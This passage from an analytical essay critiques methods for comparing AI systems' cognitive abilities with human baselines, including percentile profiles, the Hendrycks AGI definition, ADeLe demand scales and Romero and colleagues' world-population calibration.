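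| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching | 15 | 55 |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | 92 | 63 |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | 95 | 61 |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | 60 | 57 |
| Executive functions | Planning, restraint and flexible thinking | 78 | 56 |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | 97 | 64 |
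| Social cognition | Reading social situations and responding well | 78 | 59 |
| **Average** | | **75** | **60** |

System A has the higher average, but 85% of the sample learns better than it does. It might do very well in an exam and then repeat the same mistake every day in a new job. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median on any faculty as a significant weakness, likely to cause trouble in at least some real situations. A system that scores above the median on all ten faculties, like System B, should do well in many situations.

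Few people would pass that test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People's abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would pass, assuming normally distributed scores. A system that passes is therefore more consistently able than most of the sample, and most educated adults have a "significant weakness" in at least one faculty.

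The most demanding profile that Burnell and colleagues describe is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, at which a system could match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person on each faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Even the 99th percentile needs a large sample, since with 1,000 people it depends on the top ten. Testers also have to decide how to count ties, because if a task is so easy that everyone in the sample solves it, a machine that also solves it outperforms nobody.

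### Adults who finished school

The human sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a high-school diploma in the United States. Burnell and colleagues want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which require knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood, typically with the help of formal education.

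The second aim limits the first. Upper secondary schooling is far from universal, and the requirement probably leaves out something like half of the world's adults. Suppose it leaves out exactly half, and a machine at the sample's median also outperforms everyone left out. Among all adults it would then stand at

50% + 50% × 50% = 75%,

the 75th percentile. That is the largest shift possible, because many people who left school early would outscore the machine. The shift would also differ between faculties. Schooling presumably helps more with written reasoning problems than with reading a face, so the restriction raises the standard more for some faculties than for others. The alternative is to calibrate the scale on the whole world population.

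Burnell and colleagues don't specify a country. Adults who finished school in one rich country differ greatly from adults who finished school anywhere, and testing the second group would require tasks that work equally well in many languages.

Google DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* framework, from 2023, used percentiles of skilled adults, which for specialist work is a much higher standard than percentiles of all adults. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and a machine writes better code than half of those who can. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but the 95th percentile of all adults, because it also beats everyone who can't program. Comparing it with skilled adults is more useful for judging whether it could do a programmer's job, while comparing it with all adults is more useful for judging whether it has an ordinary person's range of abilities. The two comparisons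 should give similar results for abilities that nearly every adult has, such as following a conversation.

### What the contest produced

In March and April 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle ran a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The aim was to fill gaps in existing evaluations, which Burnell and colleagues found weakest for these five faculties.

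*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a set of eight simple games that was one of the winners in the executive functions category. In four of the games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku once spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. Its output described this as a critical mistake, but concluded that it had to finish what it had started. In the other four games, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which opponents. Five people tried these battle games and found them trivial, though some leading models struggled. This is useful evidence of a weakness in those models, but five people are far too few for a percentile, because each person would account for 20 points.

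*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry in the same category, in which models schedule employees' shifts. A separate program computes the best possible schedule, and each model is scored from 0 to 100 on how close its schedule comes to that one. Models averaged 81.5 on the small problems and 28.6 on the large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 84.2 across all sizes. These scores are criterion-referenced, so they show how much room for improvement remains but not whether a human manager would do better.

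The judging drew complaints. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that online commenters claimed that one winning entry was AI-generated, but the article doesn't establish whether they were right.

Google DeepMind has since launched another benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, which uses 544 simple prompts to check whether models answer everyday questions correctly every time instead of just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This is relevant to cognitive profiles, which are uncertain partly because a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

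*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large set of matched human and machine tests. It converted 258 published experiments on common-sense reasoning into a standard format. Software then turns each experiment into a web page for human participants and a matching prompt for models, so people and models get nearly the same instructions, materials and answer options. Converting an experiment takes about an hour.

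In many of the experiments, participants answer questions that have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people helped cause a bad outcome. Wu and colleagues therefore measure how closely a model's average answers follow people's average answers. Across 50 models, the best fit on text experiments was an R² of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two halves of the human sample agreed at 0.93, so random variation among the participants explains little of the gap. The fit has improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding.

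CogGym measures how closely a model resembles people, so a model with better judgement than most people could score badly on it. These results can't fill in a percentile profile, but the same software could help collect the human data that a profile needs.

Existing human baselines are often no substitute, because readers can't tell whether the conditions matched. Kang and colleagues found 49 picture-question benchmarks with a human baseline in their audit, but only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution.

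### A well-educated adult without a sample

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and scores actual models against that standard. Its scale has ten domains, each worth ten percentage points, and 100% means AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to correlate.

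| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

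Like the average in the invented profiles, the total can hide a serious weakness. A model could reach 90% by improving on GPT-5 in every other domain while still being unable to store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a model would have a form of amnesia and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They chose equal weights to reward breadth but accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

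The adult standard comes from a list of tasks rather than the scores of a sample of adults. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists use on people and chose abilities that well-educated people frequently have. Anyone can grade a model by hand, but two graders may reach different totals. A score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, which requires more than a college degree.

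Many real graduates would presumably lose points, perhaps on calculus or on keeping a musical beat. If a typical graduate scored 80%, a machine with the same score would look well short of AGI even though it matched the typical well-educated adult overall. The size of this effect is unknown without human scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why, and to describe how they arrived at any expert judgement they use instead. Its rules are for chemical and biological tests, but the same information would help here.

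GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning is also a criterion-referenced score, so it doesn't put the model at the 70th percentile of any group.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both far behind today's best models. A current model would very probably score higher. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar, and GPT-6 Astra solved most of its levels in fewer actions than the human baseline. The score for long-term memory is harder to predict because it would depend on whether a model's notes to itself count as memory.

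### Tools and speed

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not give full credit for such notes. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness, such as a very long context in place of long-term memory, or web search in place of reliable recall. They argue that these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. A long context, for instance, takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

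Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may not be separable, and a result for the bare model wouldn't show how the finished product performs. They add that the human brain also consists of interacting modules. A model that learned a board game through its own notes could therefore do well on memory in their framework and still get zero from Hendrycks and colleagues. The whole-system score is the better guide to what a product can do now, but testing the parts separately is more likely to show where it will fail on longer or less familiar work.

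The two proposals also treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten domains and give a point each for skills such as reading quickly, reacting quickly and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on speed, partly because it handled images and sound slowly. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it for every faculty, since a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a fault in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

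Faster chips could therefore raise a model's score under Hendrycks and colleagues' method without any change to the model. They wouldn't affect the percentile profile, where a system could reach the 99th percentile even if it took six hours on a task that takes a person one minute. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, but those conditions don't include a time limit. A tester would have to set one for the human sample, and viewing conditions greatly affected people's scores in Kang and colleagues' study.

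### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A common objection to both proposals is that a test validated on people may measure something else in a machine. Asking someone to repeat a list of digits backwards is a useful test partly because people can hold only a few items in mind, and the same limit affects much of their other thinking. A language model usually has the whole list in its input, so it can get full marks without the ability that the test measures in people.

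GPT-4's scores fit this concern. It received both available points for working memory in text but none of the ten for on-the-spot reasoning, although people who do well at one usually do well at the other. Testers who assumed that this pattern held for GPT-4 would have badly overestimated its reasoning.

A test can also make a machine look less able than it is. The Turn Bench account notes that any score reflects both the model's ability and how well the prompt brings it out, and suggests testing with many prompts and reporting a range of scores. It adds that decades of research connect people's test results to their success at work, but little comparable research exists for language models.

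Burnell and colleagues anticipate part of this. Their framework measures what a system accomplishes, so it doesn't depend on whether a model thinks as people do or has a mind at all. They also recommend testing each faculty with several kinds of task, which makes it harder for one shortcut to produce a high score. But they acknowledge that tests may fail to isolate the intended faculty, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They predict, for example, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks.

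Researchers could check whether a faculty such as attention is a meaningful category for machines by giving many models two sets of attention tasks and a set of reasoning tasks. If attention is such a category, scores on one attention set should predict scores on the other better than reasoning scores do. As with the AI GameStore's separate abilities, the difference may be hard to detect because stronger models tend to score higher on almost everything.

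### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring only generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one, and that a real inner property called intelligence explains success. They argue that only the first is necessary. They give the example of three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares the robot for handball and badminton and finds that it can't play polo. Another looks for a general "athletic intelligence" that may not exist. The third aims for good performance across all three sports.

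They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a whole distribution of tasks. They then argue that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average can fail in different places, one on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. They therefore plot the success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h and calculate

generality = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh.

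Here h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by the model's success rate. S is small when a model succeeds on the easier tasks and its success rate then falls sharply as difficulty increases. Dhar and colleagues regard this pattern as predictable, general behaviour.

This formula can't be used alone. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The first gets a generality of about 1.2 and the second only 0.11, although the second can do everything the first can and much more. A tester also needs to report the difficulty each model can reach.

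Dhar and colleagues also present evidence that intelligence tests are poor predictors. Models that score higher on ARC-AGI do not always rank higher on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because people's preferences depend partly on style, as the Turing test results showed. A mismatch could mean that LMArena, rather than ARC-AGI, is the poor measure of ability.

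Dhar and colleagues answer several objections. One is that developers already train models on many tasks. Dhar and colleagues reply that evaluators still treat success on a single kind of test as a sign of intelligence. Another is that a specialised system is good enough if it works, to which they reply that such systems are often brittle when the task changes. The most important objection is that intelligence must be real because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. They reply that different tasks may make overlapping demands, which would produce the same pattern without a common cause. If so, correlations between test scores can't settle whether intelligence is real, in people or in machines.

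Their own proposal calls for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but someone still has to decide what the sample should represent. The same problem arises with Legg and Hutter's reference machine and the GameStore's app charts. One answer is to use the ten faculties as a checklist to make sure that nothing important is missing, which doesn't require believing that each one names a real component of a model's mind. The main remaining difference is then the human sample. Without one, a high average over many tasks shows that a system succeeds widely, but most educated adults might still do better.

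## The world population as the comparison group

Human baselines usually come from people who are not typical of humanity, such as Jones and Bergen's students or METR's contractors. Romero and colleagues propose comparing machines with the whole world population instead. Since nobody can test everyone, they try to estimate how the world population would perform from the results of groups that researchers have already tested.

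### Samples that are easy to recruit

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, describe the same problem throughout the behavioural sciences. Researchers routinely make broad claims about human psychology from samples of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Cognition and Culture's *The weirdest people in the world?* reports that people from these societies make up as much as 80% of study participants but only 12% of the world's population. They are also outliers on many measures. A larger sample from the same places only gives a more precise figure for an unusual group.

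Romero and colleagues think the problem is worse in AI research, where human baselines often come from graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They cite a review in which Wei and colleagues found that small convenience samples are widespread. Burnell and colleagues propose limiting the sample to educated adults, which makes the comparison group explicit but still leaves out much of humanity.

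### Eighteen written rubrics

Results from different tests are comparable only if their questions are rated on the same scale. Romero and colleagues use ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe rates each question on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, a question made up of ten easy sums, all of which must be right, has a higher volume than a single easy sum but requires no more mathematical ability.

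Each demand has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+, with sample questions. Most of the knowledge rubrics follow schooling, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. For spatial reasoning, level 3 includes predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind, and level 5 includes writing instructions for assembling a complex machine.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and their consensus ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

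A model's ability on one demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time, as with METR's time horizons. The calculation includes only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and it answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the test repeated its level-5 questions 500 times, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Adding another model to the comparison also leaves the ability unchanged, whereas a model's score on the Epoch index may change.

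The ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, a simple classifier using only the ratings identifies the correctly answered one about 84% of the time. This falls to 81% for kinds of task that were not in its training data and to 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks, but that appears to be GPT-4o's figure on this measure for familiar tasks. Its figure for new tasks was 85%.

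### The same fall in success at every level

Zhou and colleagues wanted level 3 in one demand to be comparable to level 3 in another. As a rule of thumb, they assumed that about ten times fewer people succeed at each successive level. Romero and colleagues make the link to people explicit:

L = −log_B(p).

Here p is the share of all living people who would answer the question correctly, and the base B is the factor by which that share falls with each level. With B = 10, 1 person in 100 can answer a level-2 question. With B = 32, about 1 person in 1,000 can, since 32² = 1,024.

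The original scales were slightly different. Besides the rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues gave a definition based on groups of 10, 100, 1,000 people and so on. A question is at level 2 if a random group of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one person who can answer it. That requires a success rate of about 3%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Romero and colleagues approximate this with an offset of half a level, L = ½ − log_B(p), and then drop the offset from their own definition. With B = 10, the three versions give these success rates:

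| Level | Rule of thumb | With the offset | New definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 316 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The new definition is meant to give these criterion-referenced scales a common unit. If the calibration is right, the same share of people reach level 3 in reasoning as in knowledge.

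With about eight billion people alive and B = 10, some 80,000 people could answer a typical level-5 question, and only one could answer a typical question just below level 10. The scale can continue above that level, beyond human ability, but there are no human data to calibrate it there.

### Asking a language model about the world

Romero and colleagues collected questions from five sources that publish how many people answered each question correctly. PISA and TIMSS are international school assessments, ICAR is a free alternative to commercial intelligence tests, UK Biobank is a large health study, and ReliabilityBench is a benchmark for language models that also has human results.

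| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-old students in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Students aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | Mainly young people; about 75% of the original sample lived in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 adults aged 40–69 in the UK | 13, in two minutes |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 adults in the US and UK | 401 |

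None of these groups resembles the world population, so the researchers ask a language model to estimate what percentage of the world would answer a question correctly under similar conditions. They give the model the question, the group's success rate and a description of the group, and remind it to consider factors such as age, health, access to education and forgetting.

In one PISA question, students use a formula that relates the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute to work out how fast he walks. Only 19% got it right. A language model has to estimate how many of the world's adults never learned to use such a formula or have forgotten how. If it estimates that 8% of all people would succeed, the question is at level 1.1 with B = 10, and at 4% the level is 1.4. Romero and colleagues put their questions to five language models, with 27 wordings of each prompt.

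### Part of a sample against the whole

Nobody knows the true world figures, so the researchers tested the method on success rates they could check. They gave the models a subgroup's success rate on a question, such as the rate among younger participants, and asked for the rate in the full sample. The table compares the models' answers with the result of assuming that the full sample does as well as the subgroup.

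| Test | Mean error, models | Mean error, no adjustment | Correlation, models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03–0.04 | 0.068 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 0.09–0.11 | – | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| TIMSS | 0.12–0.16 | 0.129 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 is three percentage points. On ICAR, the models cut the error roughly in half. On TIMSS, three of the five models had larger errors than no adjustment, and all five produced estimates that tracked the true rates less closely. The TIMSS comparison is approximate because the two sets of figures cover different numbers of countries, but it provides no evidence that the models helped.

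Romero and colleagues attribute the weaker results on TIMSS to its more varied questions and to differences between countries. They expect better models and more data to close the gap. That is possible, but the world population is even more varied.

Even the good ICAR result shows only that a model can estimate a whole sample's success rate from a subgroup's. Extrapolating from 15-year-old students to everyone alive is a much larger step, and no test compared an estimate with the world population's actual success rate. The subgroup is also part of the sample it is compared with, which makes their success rates more alike. For example, women made up 66% of ICAR's original sample, so their success rate could not be very far from the overall one.

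The language models disagree widely about how much to adjust test-takers' results to estimate the world population's. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the students' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. These gaps seem to reflect how much each model adjusted the results, though the paper reports them as errors. No one knows the right adjustment. If 60% of students solved a question, lowering that by 9 points would give 51%, or level 0.3, while lowering it by 45 points would give 15%, or level 0.8.

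The validation also provides little evidence about difficult questions. With B = 10, level 3 corresponds to 0.1% of people and level 4 to 0.01%, so an average error of three percentage points is far too large to tell them apart.

Guessing is another problem, because a quarter of people will get a four-option question right by chance. With B = 10, such a question can't be above level 0.6, however hard it is. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple-choice, and Romero and colleagues describe no correction for guessing.

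### Bases from 32 down to almost 1

To find the base for each demand, Romero and colleagues took the questions on which no other demand was higher. They averaged the estimated world difficulty at each rubric level and fitted a straight line through the averages. If the line has slope m, the base is 10^m. A perfectly calibrated scale would have a slope of 1 and a base of 10.

| Demand | Fitted base | Fit of the line (R², 1 = perfect) | Fall in success over two levels |
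|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 0.65 | 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | 0.86 | 300-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 0.64 | 45-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 | 26-fold |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 0.98 | 10-fold |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 0.12 | 9-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 | 3-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 0.43 | 2.6-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 0.67 | 1.6-fold |

If these bases are even roughly right, the original levels are a misleading way to compare abilities. For example, a model at level 5 in comprehension and level 3 in volume is much stronger in volume relative to people, despite the lower level. By the formula, about 1 person in 10 reaches level 5 in comprehension, and only 1 in 33,000 reaches level 3 in volume.

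Those figures still rely on a formula that ignores the different starting heights of the fitted lines. With the complete lines, including the half-level offset that the researchers kept for this step, the figures become about 1 in 33 and 1 in 2,800. The model is still stronger in volume, but by much less. A base measures only how quickly questions get harder, so a tester also needs the starting point to work out how many people could answer them.

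The bases are uncertain because each line is fitted to at most five averages. The slope for social cognition was negative, which would mean that people do better on harder questions. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4. Guessing could also flatten the line for any demand that appears mostly in multiple-choice questions.

The steep line for volume presumably comes from the bottom of the scale, because questions from school and reasoning tests normally take minutes. Level 5 for volume means at least 16 hours of work, and each level is about ten times as long as the one below, so level 4 should begin at around an hour and a half. The paper explains the base for volume partly by language models' difficulty with long inputs, which is puzzling because the base is meant to describe people.

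### Circularity and cultural bias

We can define a scale by human performance and still use it to compare machines with humans, though this may seem circular. Romero and colleagues reply that we could define a unit of length as the average human foot, then use it to measure people's feet and other objects. They are right that a unit can be arbitrary. Once the scale is fixed, a particular group of people or a machine can score above or below the world average.

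However, the reply doesn't address the role of language models, which rate the questions, estimate how the world would do, and are then measured on the resulting scale. If the models all underestimate how many people can do mental arithmetic, arithmetic questions would get too high a level, and any model that answered them correctly would get too much credit. Zhou and colleagues checked the ratings against human raters, but nobody has checked the world estimates in a similar way. Success rates for many of the questions are public, so the models may have seen some of those rates in training, which would make the validation look better than it should.

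Romero and colleagues found a clear cultural pattern in the TIMSS results. They sorted countries into two clusters by how well the models' estimates matched the real results. In the better cluster, which includes the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the correlation was about 0.59. In the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the models' estimates were almost unrelated to which questions were harder. Sorting countries this way will always produce a better and a worse cluster, but the concentration of English-speaking countries in the better one is unlikely to be due to chance.

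The researchers argue that this shows the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data increases. That is useful to know, but it is a weak defence of a global scale, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best. Finland's place in the worse cluster also suggests that the bias isn't simply towards WEIRD societies. Romero and colleagues suspect that the models misjudge the order in which some countries teach subjects.

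Culture also influences the rubrics. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all taxonomies of ability are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them.

The world population includes babies and people with dementia, so Romero and colleagues warn that "human level" may be easier for AI to reach than with a sample of healthy, educated adults. On a logarithmic scale, the effect is often small. If a quarter of all people were too young or too ill to answer any question, including them would raise a question's level by only 0.12 with B = 10, but by 0.6 with comprehension's base of 1.6.

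### A scale made from text questions

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab reanalysed the data in *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* and judged the extrapolation to the whole world "too fragile for now". It instead used the 13- and 14-year-olds who answered 183 TIMSS questions as the comparison group. It represented a student at about the 80th percentile by a hypothetical one who solves every question that at least 20% of students solved and fails all the others. Real students are less consistent, but the method doesn't require guessing how untested people would perform.

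Language models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of demands that the analysis could compare. The best models have since passed level 5 on every demand. The scale has no maximum, but ADeLe's first version has no questions above level 5, so the test can saturate and the scores of the strongest models are extrapolations.

ADeLe and the world calibration use only text questions, without interaction. The ADeLe Team expects to extend the scales to systems that use images or control a body. So far nobody has calibrated an interactive test against the world population.

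ARC-AGI-3 shows how difficult that would be. Its score depends on the number of actions, so a tester would first need to set a pass mark, such as finishing the game. The rubrics would also need to cover exploration and learning during the test. There is also little human data. Only 11 people tried the game s5i5, and four finished it, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 69% among people like them. With B = 10, the game could be anywhere from level 0.2 to level 1.0, and that range doesn't include the error in a language model's estimate of how the rest of the world would do.
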